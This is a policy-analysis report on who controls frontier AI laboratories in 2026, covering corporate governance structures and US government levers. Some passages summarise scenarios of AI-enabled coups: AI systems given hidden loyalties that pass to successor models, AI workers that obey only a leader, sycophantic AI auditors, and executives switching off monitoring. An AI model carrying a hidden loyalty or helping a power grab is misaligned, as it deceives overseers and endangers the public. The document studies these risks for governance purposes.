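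Two security incidents at AI laboratories became public in October 2026. Police arrested an OpenAI engineer whom they accused of hiding a recording device in an executive conference room (TechSpot, *OpenAI employee arrested*, 2026). The engineer has pleaded not guilty. At Anthropic, AI agents run by the security startup Cathedral got into business systems in less than 12 hours through another company's software, and reached salary records and internal messages (eSecurity Planet, *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems*, 2026).

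OpenAI saw no sign that anyone had obtained weights, and Anthropic said that its weights and source code had stayed safe. But a rival can learn a useful training method from a conversation or a message without taking any weights. Public cases also can't show how common theft is, because a successful thief would try to leave no trace, and a company that discovered a theft might not disclose it.

Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic, which now competes with OpenAI for first place. There are no public figures on how many researchers move between frontier laboratories or how much knowledge each takes along, so the best evidence on how staff moves spread knowledge is indirect. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist pointed out in November 2026 that the rate at which OpenAI's scores were rising roughly doubled in 2024, while Anthropic's did so only in late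 2025, and asked whether Anthropic had just adopted large-scale reasoning training later than OpenAI.

METR, by contrast, attributed most of Anthropic's current speed-up to AI assistance. If nostalgebraist is right, a good part of the speed-up came from methods spreading between laboratories, and a laboratory that adopted a rival's method a year late still overtook that rival.

Companies publish less about their methods than they used to. Fudan University, summarising Stanford's 2026 AI Index, reports that developers released 80 of the 95 notable models of 2025 without their training code, and that only four were fully open-source. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose the size of their models or training data. But open-weight developers, most prominently Chinese ones, still release working models. Bogaart and colleagues describe a test in which Z.ai's GLM-5.3 broke into six versions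 of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each, working from security fixes that had not yet reached users. Such attacks used to require considerable expertise or special access to a frontier model.

*The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026) found that the cost of a given level of performance on five benchmarks has fallen by about 47% a quarter since 2023, or 13-fold a year. At that rate, a capability costs less than a fifth as much after eight months. A follower that matches the leader's eight-month-old model can therefore offer that capability to far more people than could afford it when it was new.

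The leader's costs fall too, so this trend makes old capabilities more widely available but may not narrow the gap at the frontier. It is also weak evidence of what training a new model costs.

### What holds followers back

The cost of training a frontier model has been rising about 3.5-fold a year, according to Epoch AI. If that continued, the equivalent of today's $1 billion run would cost about $12 billion in two years. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, compares the income available to pay for such runs. Anthropic was earning at a rate of $65 billion a year and OpenAI $40 billion, while six leading Chinese companies together earned about $11 billion from AI. Private investment is even more unequal, at $285.9 billion in the United States and $12.4 billion in China.

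Some followers have kept competing despite low revenue because investors can cover the shortfall. Z.ai took in $105 million in 2025. It went public in Hong Kong in January 2026 at a value of $7 billion, and by July it was worth $65 billion, as CAISI noted in its assessment of GLM-5.2. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, sees China's strength in its dozens of capable developers, compared with three American companies at the frontier. To stay ahead of them all, a leader has to outpace whichever is doing best at the time.

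American export controls restrict China's access to the most advanced AI chips, regardless of how much it can spend, and limit what Chinese manufacturers can build. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps about 1% by 2028 if it can't get foreign memory chips. Huawei's large data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has about 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2.

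American export controls on chips don't fully block Chinese companies' access to compute. Chinese trade figures show $3.8 billion worth of servers arriving from Malaysia between April 2024 and June 2025, but Malaysia's figures show only $0.6 billion in server exports to China. Epoch AI considers this discrepancy consistent with smuggling, though it isn't proof. Epoch AI also explains that American rules generally allow Chinese companies to rent chips in other countries. A count of the chips inside China therefore misses some of the compute that Chinese developers use.

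Even so, Chinese developers have stayed within months of the frontier with a small share of the world's chips. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored almost the same as GPT-5, released about eight and a half months earlier, and Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek used roughly a seventh of the training compute. The estimate for GPT-5 is speculative, and a final training run uses only part of the compute a laboratory needs. But the comparison suggests that waiting a few months and learning from others can make up for a large shortage of chips. If so, export controls would delay a follower but not stop it. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, reported in late November that export controls and a crackdown on distillation could together lengthen the delay to nine months.

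### If AI did the research

Automating AI research would make the distribution of chips more important, because chips would also run the AI systems doing the research. Stewart cites an estimate that the AI chips shipped through 2027 could run between 30 and 170 million frontier agents at once. If the United States had 72% of those chips and China had 10%, there would be about seven American agents for every Chinese one.

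In the growth model with an *r* of 0.7 and no copying, a permanent 7.2-fold advantage in research chips eventually makes the leader's software about 100 times better than its rival's. With an *r* of 0.5, it becomes about 7 times better. Both figures assume that each country operates as one laboratory. If the largest American laboratory had a fifth of American compute and China pooled all of its own, that laboratory's advantage in chips would be only 1.4-fold, and its software would eventually be about 2.3 times better at an *r* of 0.7. Much of a national lead therefore depends on whether a government or a merger brings the country's chips under common control.

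A very large data centre takes about two years to build, so a follower that noticed a rapid acceleration could not overcome a chip shortage in the first year by building one. It would have to rent existing machines or take them from other uses.

Secrecy would probably increase too. Distillation works only on a model that outsiders can use, and half of the interviewees in Field and colleagues' study who gave a clear answer expected companies to keep AI systems that do research to themselves. A laboratory with few human staff would also have fewer people who could leave for a rival or publish what they knew. Falling prices would still spread older capabilities, perhaps faster than now, but followers would be learning from models increasingly far behind those the laboratories used internally.

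AI self-improvement would make stealing model weights more rewarding, because the thief would get a research workforce and not just a product that goes out of date within months. A state with plenty of compute but a weaker laboratory would gain the most, while a small company with few chips could do much less with the same weights.

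## Company documents: who holds control inside a laboratory

An automated research workforce serves whoever gives it instructions, and several groups inside a company may claim the right to give them. Charters, voting agreements and contracts set out who can appoint the executives, overrule them or cut off their access to computers. Anthropic published an unusually detailed set of these documents on 26 October 2026, ahead of its Nasdaq listing.

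### Anthropic's trust and its founders

According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), two bodies hold most of the formal power once the company is listed. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company, elects and removes a majority of the board. The Founder LLC, a separate company owned by the seven co-founders, receives one special share immediately before Anthropic completes the share sale. That share carries 50.1% of the vote on almost everything else shareholders decide.

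| Class of stock | Main holders | Votes | Financial rights |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors and founders | The other 49.9% of the general vote | Yes |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Certain limited matters only | No |
| F (one share) | Founder LLC | 50.1% of the general vote | No |
| N | Business partners such as Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires it | Yes |
| T (one share) | Long-Term Benefit Trust | Most of the board seats | No |

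The founders' voting power hardly depends on how much of the company they own. *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that each of the seven founders has about 240 million Class A shares. It also reports that 846.8 million shares are about 5% of the company, which implies that the seven together own roughly a tenth of it. Each has pledged to give away 80% of their equity. They would then own about 2% of the company but still hold 50.1% of the vote, which new share issues can't dilute.

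No founder controls the special share alone. According to *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026), a majority of the founders still in the LLC must agree on how to vote it. If they can't, its votes generally split in the same proportions as the Class A votes. The share disappears once the LLC has had fewer than three founders for 90 days. Four founders could decide the general vote while all seven are in the LLC, and two could if only three remained. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the chief executive, Dario Amodei, also votes the shares of two charities under agreements the charities cannot revoke.

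The trust's power over the board does not expire, but the trustees have no authority over daily management or strategy. If they objected to how executives were using a self-improvement loop, they would have to persuade the directors they had chosen, or replace them. The directors would then have to give the chief executive new orders or appoint someone else. That might take weeks, and Forethought estimated that fully automated research could double the efficiency of AI software in a month or two.

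The trust can also lose its majority when a seat is empty. Anthropic announced in April 2026 that the trust's appointees had become a majority of the board, but one of them resigned in May. The seat was still empty on 7 October, when *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) described the rules in force before the listing. The trust had chosen three of the six sitting directors, and shareholders had chosen the other three, including Amodei, the chief executive. Under those rules the chief executive breaks ties, so Amodei could decide an evenly split vote.

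The founders may be able to overrule the trust as well. The charter that loops examined gave shareholders no way to do this without the trust's consent, but loops guessed that the trust agreement, then unpublished, provided one. Anthropic has since published the agreement, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes that the founders can overrule the trust if the employees join them. Staff therefore have a formal say in such a dispute. Employees lose their Class E stock if they go to work for a competitor, and a company that replaced most of its staff with AI would have far fewer employees holding it. The founders might then need the agreement of only the few employees they had chosen to keep.

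Anthropic (2026) describes the trust as a check on how the company develops and deploys AI, and Mowshowitz expects the trust to run the company if enough founders leave. The four current trustees are the head of a global health organisation, the head of a national security think tank, a former chair of the Federal Reserve and a physicist. Mowshowitz thinks they look suited to corporate governance but not to AI safety in particular. Trustees with little experience of AI research would depend on the company's staff or AI systems for information about what a self-improvement loop was doing.

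Stopping the loop would also mean abandoning "closing the loop", which Mowshowitz identifies in the filing as Anthropic's core business plan. Anthropic told investors that it would lose to its rivals if it failed to close the loop. The directors could still lawfully choose to stop, because Anthropic is a public benefit corporation. They must balance shareholders' financial interests against the interests of the people its conduct affects and against its stated purpose, the responsible development of AI for humanity's long-term benefit.

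Amazon's and Google's Class N stock carries no votes, but the two companies rent Anthropic most of its compute and help pay for it. Google can tie $30 billion of its funding to revenue targets, and Amazon's money also depends on milestones. The chip company Broadcom has agreed to accept up to $42 billion of chip rent in interest-bearing notes instead of cash. Anthropic blacked out the revenue targets and many other terms, so outsiders can't tell how easily these companies could slow its research by withholding money.

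### OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI

OpenAI has a similar pair of bodies. Since October 2025 a nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, has had the power to appoint and remove the directors of the public benefit corporation that runs the business. A safety committee at the foundation can order the company to hold back a model's release. But almost the same people sat on both boards when the arrangement began, including the chief executive, Sam Altman. The committee's most clearly defined power is also over releases, and a laboratory can run a self-improvement loop without releasing anything.

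OpenAI agreed to this structure with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who oversee the nonprofit. The agreement may not be permanent. Fortune (2026) quoted a critic who would not be surprised if OpenAI asked to change it to make a stock-market listing easier.

Google DeepMind is a division of Alphabet, Google's parent company, and no trust or foundation oversees it. DeepMind sought more legal independence, but Google ended the talks in 2021. DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, directs the research and answers to Alphabet's management and board. Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, together hold a majority of Alphabet's votes through shares that carry ten votes each, so they could replace its directors if they agreed.

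xAI belongs to the rocket company SpaceX, as Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) noted. Elon Musk founded and runs SpaceX, and its past filings with the US communications regulator have shown Musk with a large majority of the votes. Of the four laboratories, xAI comes closest to having one person who can both direct the research and choose the people who might object to it.

| Laboratory | Who could redirect automated research | Who could replace them | Who else could stop or slow it |
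|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Chief executive and senior researchers | The board, most of which the trust elects | Cloud companies and chip suppliers |
| OpenAI | Chief executive and senior researchers | The board, which the foundation appoints | The foundation's safety committee (for releases) and cloud companies |
| Google DeepMind | Its chief executive and Alphabet's management | Alphabet's board, which Page and Brin can outvote | Few outside companies, since Google owns its chips |
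| xAI | Musk | SpaceX's board, if it could act against Musk | Few outside companies, since it has its own large data centres |

### Formal authority in a crisis

OpenAI's board had the legal power to dismiss Altman and did so on 17 November 2023. More than 700 of about 770 employees then signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft. Altman returned as chief executive within five days, and three of the four directors behind the dismissal lost their seats. OpenAI's charter gave employees no role in choosing the chief executive, so a reader could not have predicted this outcome from the charter alone.

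The threat worked because OpenAI could not train models without its researchers. In a fully automated laboratory, the result would depend on whose orders the AI systems followed. If they obeyed the board, the directors could dismiss the chief executive and continue the research. If they obeyed the chief executive, the directors might be locked out of the company's computers while the research continued without them.

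Charters don't usually specify who can change the instructions given to AI researchers, copy the weights or switch off the monitoring. Those powers come with system permissions, and an engineer may have more of them than a director. A founder whom the staff trust can also have far more influence than the voting rules give them, as Altman did. The voting rules at the four laboratories are therefore better evidence of who would win a long court case than of who would control the self-improvement loop in the first few days of a dispute.

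### Three mechanisms for seizing power

In Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar describe three mechanisms by which a small group, or even one person, could use AI to take over a state. They assume AI systems that surpass the best human experts at tasks such as designing weapons, planning strategy and breaking into computers. They think the leaders of AI companies, heads of state and military officials are most likely to attempt a coup.

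A leader could replace people with AI workers loyal only to the leader. Even a dictator needs soldiers, officials and workers, any of whom might refuse an order. In one scenario, a company trains an AI system to replace its senior engineers and follow any legal instruction. Some engineers ask for stricter ethical limits, but managers persuade the company that these would hurt productivity. The finished system follows unethical instructions if they are legal, including some that later help with a coup. In another scenario, an army rushes to deploy robot soldiers that must obey both the law and the head of state, without specifying which comes first.

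Developers could also give AI systems hidden loyalties. Such a system would appear to serve the public or its owner while secretly working for someone else. A chief executive whose researchers were all obedient AI systems could tell them to build this loyalty into the next generation. Without another human order, that generation could pass it on to its successors, and eventually to systems that the army or government used.

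The third mechanism is exclusive access to the strongest systems. Executives or officials might reserve these for themselves, arguing that wider access would be a security risk or slow the work. They could then use millions of copies to design weapons, plan a political campaign or find weaknesses in a constitution. Davidson and colleagues calculate that one project could run between 1 and 10 billion copies by 2030 if AI used computation as efficiently as the human brain. The estimate Stewart cited for the world's AI chips is much lower, but even a small fraction of that number of copies would exceed the staff of any laboratory.

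Exclusive access makes the other two mechanisms easier, because a chief executive could use the best AI to hide a loyalty from auditors with weaker tools. It is also the only one of the three that doesn't require the government or army to adopt AI first, because an executive could start with the company's own models.

The difficult step is turning better advice and software into physical force. Davidson and colleagues argue that past coups have succeeded with only a few battalions when the plotters could keep other forces from intervening. A group with factories might build autonomous weapons without human workers who could expose the plan. It might instead hack the army's weapons, if the army had already automated some of them. The paper's scenarios make a coup conceivable but give little basis for estimating its probability.

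Davidson and colleagues say that having several equally advanced laboratories would lower the risk but not remove it. Making AI reliably follow instructions would not remove it either, because the AI might then follow a plotter's instructions. Someone properly appointed by the trust, the founders and the board could still give a dangerous order, and they could intervene only if they found out about it.

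### How staff limit their leaders

At present, boards and journalists often find out about such things from employees. Suppose 200 people know enough about a plan to expose it, and each has an independent 2% chance of doing so. The chance that at least one of them does is

1 − 0.98^200 ≈ 98%

With five people, it falls to about 10%. The first figure is too high because real colleagues don't decide independently and may share beliefs, fears and financial interests. Even so, a plan that five people can keep secret may be almost impossible to keep secret among 200.

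Staff also limit what leaders can do without going public. They can ask for reasons, work slowly or refuse, and a leader who expects them to object may never give the order. Lawyers, sales staff and press officers know part of what a company is doing and talk to people outside it. If AI takes over their work as well, directors and regulators may have to rely on reports that AI systems wrote for the executives.

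Disagreement from staff can prevent honest mistakes as well as abuses. If a chief executive has a badly flawed plan for a new model, experienced researchers may point out the flaws. AI systems could do the same, but a system trained to please the person in charge might praise the plan instead. The company could then go ahead with a dangerous training run even though nobody involved had wanted power.

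A laboratory with few essential employees is also easier to seize. Anyone who wanted to take over OpenAI in 2023 would have needed hundreds of researchers to keep working, and those researchers had just shown that they could refuse together. An intruder at an automated laboratory might need only the machines, the passwords and the cooperation of a few people, and five people are easier to threaten, bribe or replace than 700. An executive who automates the staff's work may therefore lose the company to a colleague, a foreign intelligence service or a government, though the new owner might still struggle to run it.

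### What might take the place of staff

Automation could make human researchers more valuable for a while, because each new hire may add more when one person can direct more AI systems. Anthropic's measurements fit this so far, since people there still choose the problems and human code review has become a bottleneck. If so, researchers would keep some bargaining power, as they do in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*.

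However, very few people might hold that bargaining power. Ten senior researchers might become indispensable and extremely well paid while hundreds of others could no longer see the work. The company would have trouble ignoring those ten, but far fewer people would have to stay quiet to keep a plan secret. The ten would also keep their bargaining power only until AI could choose problems and judge results as well as they could.

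AI systems could do some of the checking. A laboratory with a million AI systems doing research could assign 10,000 of them to read every change to the code, question unusual instructions and report to the board. People have never had time to check research that closely. But the laboratory's executives might write these auditors' instructions and receive their reports, and would then be supervising themselves.

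The chance of a whistleblower is also different with AI. If 200 auditors are copies of one model, they will tend to overlook the same things and will share any hidden loyalty, so they may be hardly more likely to expose a plan than a single auditor. Auditors built on another company's model would be more independent, but they would still need access to the systems they were checking and a way to reach someone who could act.

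Leaders might also hold back for fear of losing their own positions. Altman returned to OpenAI because the staff wanted him back, and a chief executive who had replaced the staff with AI could not count on such support. Deputies have even more reason to worry. Davidson and colleagues point out that a successful coup leader could replace even the closest allies with AI, so those allies would do better to refuse while their help was still necessary. They also argue that powerful people who can't tell who would win have a reason to support limits on everyone.

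Competition weakens this restraint. A laboratory that keeps people for oversight has to pay their salaries and work at their speed, while a rival may do neither. A frightened leader may also automate faster, hoping to get too far ahead for anyone to interfere. A chief executive who expected the government to take over the laboratory might keep more staff to make the laboratory harder to seize, or hide how little the company still needed them.

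## Recent cases: how governments have asserted control over laboratories

In 2026 the US government blacklisted Anthropic as a military supplier, forced it to withdraw its two newest models, and reportedly asked it and OpenAI to pause a line of research. The first two actions determined who could use finished models. Only the request, which is the least well documented of the three, would have changed what a laboratory's own AI systems worked on.

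### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025, but the two could not agree on how the military might use Claude. Anthropic wanted assurances that nobody would use it for fully autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance, while the Pentagon wanted access for all lawful purposes, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). In February 2026 President Donald Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models. The Pentagon then labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, the first time it had done so to a US company, according to the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank. OpenAI made a deal with the Pentagon within hours, Fortune reported.

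Any customer can stop buying. The label went further, because it also restricted defence contractors' use of Claude in their work for the Pentagon. The department relied on two separate legal designations, so Anthropic had to fight in two courts:

- In March, a federal judge temporarily blocked one designation as "contrary to law and arbitrary and capricious", as Semafor's *A US judge blocked the Pentagon’s designation of Anthropic* reported.
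- In April, the federal appeals court in Washington refused to suspend the blacklisting, according to the Associated Press' *Appeals court decides against Anthropic in latest round of its AI battle* (2026).
- In August, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco ruled the first designation unlawful. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) quotes Lin's remark that the Pentagon had gone on seeking work with Anthropic, which did not fit "a genuine fear that Anthropic is a saboteur".
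- On 25 September, the appeals court upheld the second designation by two votes to one. Anthropic said it was considering a further appeal.

Anthropic's win in San Francisco made little practical difference. Days after Lin's ruling, Undersecretary Emil Michael announced that the company was still a designated supply-chain risk, according to the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling* (2026). CCIA, a trade association, fears in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the appeals ruling lets the government treat many more kinds of conduct as a supply-chain risk.

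The Pentagon punished Anthropic for its refusal, but Anthropic kept its weights, its research programme and its limits on military use. The department could also do without Anthropic because OpenAI was ready to take its place. If one laboratory's models were far better than everyone else's, a government that refused to buy them would mostly hurt itself.

### The June order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

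At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June 2026, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department. The letter required a licence before any foreign national, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, could use Claude Fable 5 or Claude Mythos 5, inside or outside the United States. Anthropic had about 90 minutes to comply, according to Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). It couldn't check its users' nationality that quickly, so it switched both models off for everyone. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that it would comply but disagreed with the order.

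The government used export-control law, which it had previously applied to AI almost entirely by controlling chip exports. It can notify one company that it needs a licence by sending an "is informed" letter, which takes effect immediately, without the public consultation that a new regulation requires. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds in the letter: a power to place interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, and a rule against exports that might reach the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia.

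Neither ground fitted the order well. Commerce had advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using cloud software remotely does not count as an export, and the House of Representatives had passed a bill in January to extend the law to remote access. The Harvard Law Review notes that the military-intelligence rule applies to a defined list of countries, while the order covered foreigners from every country. Even so, Rozenshtein (2026) thought in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that the order had a more plausible legal basis than the Pentagon's blacklisting.

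Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's backers, had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards against hacking. David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI adviser, said that Anthropic had refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model. *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (Lawrence, 2026) quotes an unnamed official who blamed the company's "recklessness". Anthropic replied that the technique exposed only a few minor, known vulnerabilities, which other public models could also find. More than 80 cybersecurity executives signed a letter calling the threat overstated.

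S&P Global (2026) reported that Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce official in charge of export controls, told a House committee that the order had no interagency review and had not needed one. Commerce alone could therefore take two of the world's most capable models off the market in an evening.

On 26 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick allowed Anthropic's foreign staff and a list of trusted partners to use Mythos 5. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported that Anthropic had by then committed to working with the government on standards and releases. On 30 June, Lutnick withdrew all the controls, 18 days after imposing them. In return, Anthropic had agreed to look for and address security risks, work with the government on rules for current and future releases, and report malicious activity. It also offered officials access to new models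 before release, as well as compute for joint research.

In his letter, Lutnick reserved the right to bring back the licence requirement "should circumstances change" (techpartner.news, *US lifts curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*). According to Spencer Fane, the government set no criteria for doing so and promised Anthropic no notice, hearing or appeal. The threat may therefore influence Anthropic's decisions long after the order ended. A presidential order of 2 June had ruled out mandatory licensing of AI models, but by the end of the month OpenAI was also releasing GPT-5.6 only to approved customers at the government's request.

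The order didn't stop Anthropic's research. It applied to foreigners, so American staff could in principle have continued to use both models inside the company. Losing its foreign researchers for longer would have hurt Anthropic, and Rozenshtein warned that a lasting ban would make it hard for US laboratories to recruit abroad. But this pressure works only on a laboratory that needs human researchers. One that had automated its research could lose every foreign employee and hardly slow down, as long as it could afford to lose the sales.

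### Engineers at the NSA

While the Pentagon was calling Anthropic a risk, the company was reportedly lending engineers to the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks codes and collects electronic intelligence for the United States. *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* (Goldstein, 2026) mentions press reports from June that half a dozen engineers were working on offensive cyber operations, presumably against China and Iran. This account is second-hand and describes no legal compulsion, and companies commonly send staff to help customers use their products.

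The NSA is part of the defence department, so one branch of the department may have depended on Anthropic's people while another tried to exclude its products. The arrangement is also the clearest 2026 example of the shared staff that can produce a lab-state complex. Six engineers don't give either partner control of the other, but the agency could learn from them how to run and adapt the models, which would make it less dependent on the company in a later dispute. The company could learn which capabilities the agency wants most.

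### The Super Intelligence Force

On 4 October Trump announced a task force on AI after meeting the heads of the largest AI companies, according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs the task force, and that the charter it adopted on 15 October gave it 120 days, until 12 February 2027, to settle how the government should handle AI.

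So far the Force has relied on warnings and voluntary pledges. It told companies it would not tolerate "delayed notification, inadequate corrective action, and a failure to take responsibility". It also asked the president's science advisers for a report on cybersecurity, biological risks, and "model control and accountability". The Force did not discuss new laws or rules at its first meeting. A working group will follow up on an accord that AI chief executives signed in September, which Trump has called "morally binding".

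Its most useful product may be a system for laboratories to report security breaches and other incidents early. A government can't respond to a self-improvement loop that it doesn't know about, and METR needed eleven weeks inside Anthropic to establish how fast Anthropic's research was accelerating. Emil Michael, the official building the system, announced in September that Anthropic was still blacklisted. Anthropic will therefore report incidents to an official of the department it is suing, which could make it more reluctant to volunteer information.

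### The request to pause cryptography research

Researchers testing unreleased models at Anthropic and OpenAI separately discovered mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, and told the government. On 2 December, the NSA and two other agencies announced that AI companies had disclosed such discoveries, which the agencies said posed no "immediate and widespread threat" (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*).

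A day later, *The New York Times* reported that the NSA had asked both companies weeks earlier to pause their cryptography research. According to Faisal (2026), in *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*, the agency wanted any further work to go to a small team that coordinates closely with it. On 5 December the companies issued a joint statement, published by Anthropic (2026), that neither confirms nor denies a request and announces no pause. The companies had restricted access to their findings and were consulting the government about what to disclose and when. They argued that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making the same discoveries.

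The next day, VandeHei (2026) gave a broader account in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, reporting that officials feared China might steal the work and that it was unclear whether every laboratory had paused. VandeHei also reported that the NSA sometimes slows unreleased models and that the administration has "rejected or pulled back several models", but the article names no sources for either claim. Barrett (2026) reported in *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* that the NSA disputed the reports on 8 December and said it was not slowing AI. The existence of the findings and the consultations is therefore well established, but the request to pause is not.

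If the reports are right, this case comes closest to control of a self-improvement loop. The Pentagon and Commerce disputes were about finished models, whereas this request concerned which questions a laboratory's researchers and AI systems may pursue. A government could make the same kind of request about research that speeds up AI development, or allow such research only in a team it supervised, and outsiders might not know. Neither company has described a legal order, but a laboratory that had just seen the June letter might comply without one.

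### From buying less to taking over

These cases used only some of the powers available to a government. The table arranges those powers roughly from weak to strong.

| Lever | What the government can do | Use on US laboratories |
|---|---|---|
| Procurement | Stop buying a product, or keep contractors from using it | Anthropic, since February 2026 |
| Information demands | Require documents, testimony or reports of incidents | Anthropic and OpenAI, in 2026 |
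| Export control | Require a licence before foreigners can use a model | Anthropic, in June 2026 |
| Classification | Make research secret and decide who may see it | No public case, though the reported NSA request would have had a similar effect |
| Compulsory production orders | Make a company accept government work and put it first | No public case |
| Ownership | Acquire shares and vote them | Not part of any of these cases |
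| Seizure | Take over the buildings, machines and weights | None |

The Federal Trade Commission made the clearest demand for information. It confirmed in October that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible consumer-protection violations. Officials can't direct research through a subpoena, but they can use one to learn what research a laboratory is doing that they might later direct.

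Under the executive order on classification, US officials can generally classify information only if the government owns it, controls it or had someone produce it. A laboratory's private research usually doesn't qualify, although nuclear weapons design and some patent applications have separate rules. In 1978 the government put a secrecy order on a patent application by George Davida, a professor in Wisconsin, for a cipher device, but withdrew the order within months after protests. Research by a team working under an NSA contract would be much easier to classify, so a voluntary arrangement can give the government a power it previously lacked.

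The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets a president require companies to prioritize national defence contracts. In 2023 President Joe Biden issued an order that used the act to make developers report on their largest training runs. Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Using the act to compel a laboratory to train or adapt a model would go much further. According to Tech Jacks Solutions, Reuters reported that Trump declined in June to rule out using the act against Anthropic but doubted that it was necessary.

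The US government acquired about 10% of the chipmaker Intel in August 2025. The terms on which Commerce lifted its June order gave the government no stake in Anthropic. Buying ordinary shares in the company would give it little control, because the founders' special share outvotes all the others on most matters. A board seat, a veto or access to the computers would give it more influence over research.

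Seizure has the weakest legal support in peacetime. In 1952 the Supreme Court ruled that President Harry Truman could not take over the country's steel mills during the Korean War without authority from Congress. The owners of a seized laboratory could also claim compensation, which for Anthropic might exceed a trillion dollars. The steel companies got their mills back undamaged after about two months, but officials who held a laboratory for that long could keep a copy of its weights, its most valuable asset, after returning everything else.

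The levers' effects also don't have to follow this order. The June export order deprived Anthropic of its newest products for 18 days, while a small federal shareholding might change nothing. The levers affect different parts of the loop, too. Procurement and export control mainly affect the release of models. Classification can affect research, and only seizure or something close to it gives a government the weights, the compute and the power to instruct the AI researchers together.

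### The nationalisation debate

Supporters of a national project argue that private companies can't protect something so dangerous. In *America's Superintelligence Project*, Jeremie and Edouard Harris (2025) describe the laboratories as badly exposed to Chinese espionage. They want highly secure data centres, which take so long to build that work would have to begin early. They also worry about who would control the finished system, and want checks on whoever is in charge. A national project would reduce the danger of a company becoming the sole controller, but the government running it would be a stronger candidate for that role.

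Ackerman argues for public ownership from the left. Two arguments for that position do not depend on a race with China. The first is that AI labour could replace most human work and send the income to whoever owns the systems, so public ownership would give everyone a share. The second is that voters can remove a government but not a chief executive. This second argument depends on elections working properly, and a government that controlled the world's best AI research would have unusual means of influencing voters and of doing without officials who might refuse an unlawful order. A state could also own a laboratory without giving ministers a say over its daily research, much as many countries keep their central banks independent.

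Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute argues against government control, and the institute's criticisms of the June order support his view. It says officials published no criteria, gave Anthropic less process than even the voluntary system offered, and applied the rule to a company they already disliked. The Cato Institute, another free-market think tank, objects that a genuine security rule would have covered other laboratories' comparable models. If officials treat one supplier this way while several compete, a government that owned the only frontier laboratory would face even fewer outside limits.

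One can reject state ownership and still accept some state authority. Days before the June order, Dario Amodei had argued that the government should be able to block a model when outside assessments found unacceptable risks, with protection against political favouritism. Rozenshtein likewise wants Congress to set standards and a process. Officials and companies face few limits in a lab-state complex built on private letters and requests, and a law of this kind would limit both.

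The strongest practical reason to doubt that a government could run a laboratory it took over has been that the researchers would leave, as most of OpenAI's staff threatened to do in 2023. In June 2026 the commentator Andrew Curran replied to the economist Tyler Cowen that automated research would remove this obstacle, because the government could run a laboratory without its staff.

The force of Curran's argument depends on how much human work remains. Suppose that people's tasks take up half of each development cycle, and that after a seizure inexperienced replacements take five times as long over them. The cycle then takes

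0.5 + 0.5 × 5 = 3

times as long, and the laboratory falls behind. If people's tasks take up only 5% of the cycle, the result is

0.95 + 0.05 × 5 = 1.2

times as long, a delay that most governments would accept. The seized laboratory could even recover the lost time by learning to automate the remaining tasks.

By these standards, a government takeover of Anthropic in 2026 would probably have failed, because people there still chose which research problems to work on. The government would also have needed the cloud companies' data centres. Officials who expect full automation soon might reasonably wait for it before attempting a takeover, and use export controls and requests in the meantime.

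A takeover would also remove limits a company had placed on its customers. In the Pentagon dispute, the contract language barring domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons worked only because Anthropic could refuse to change it. A government with the model's weights and a staff of AI researchers could train a version without such limits and without needing any employee's agreement.

### How China directs its laboratories

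China's frontier laboratories are mostly private companies too, but the state can influence them in more ways and they are less able to resist. Many large companies have Communist Party committees. The National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires every organisation to support the state's intelligence work. Since 2023, developers have had to register generative AI services with the internet regulator and pass a security assessment before offering certain services to the public, so licensing before release is routine.

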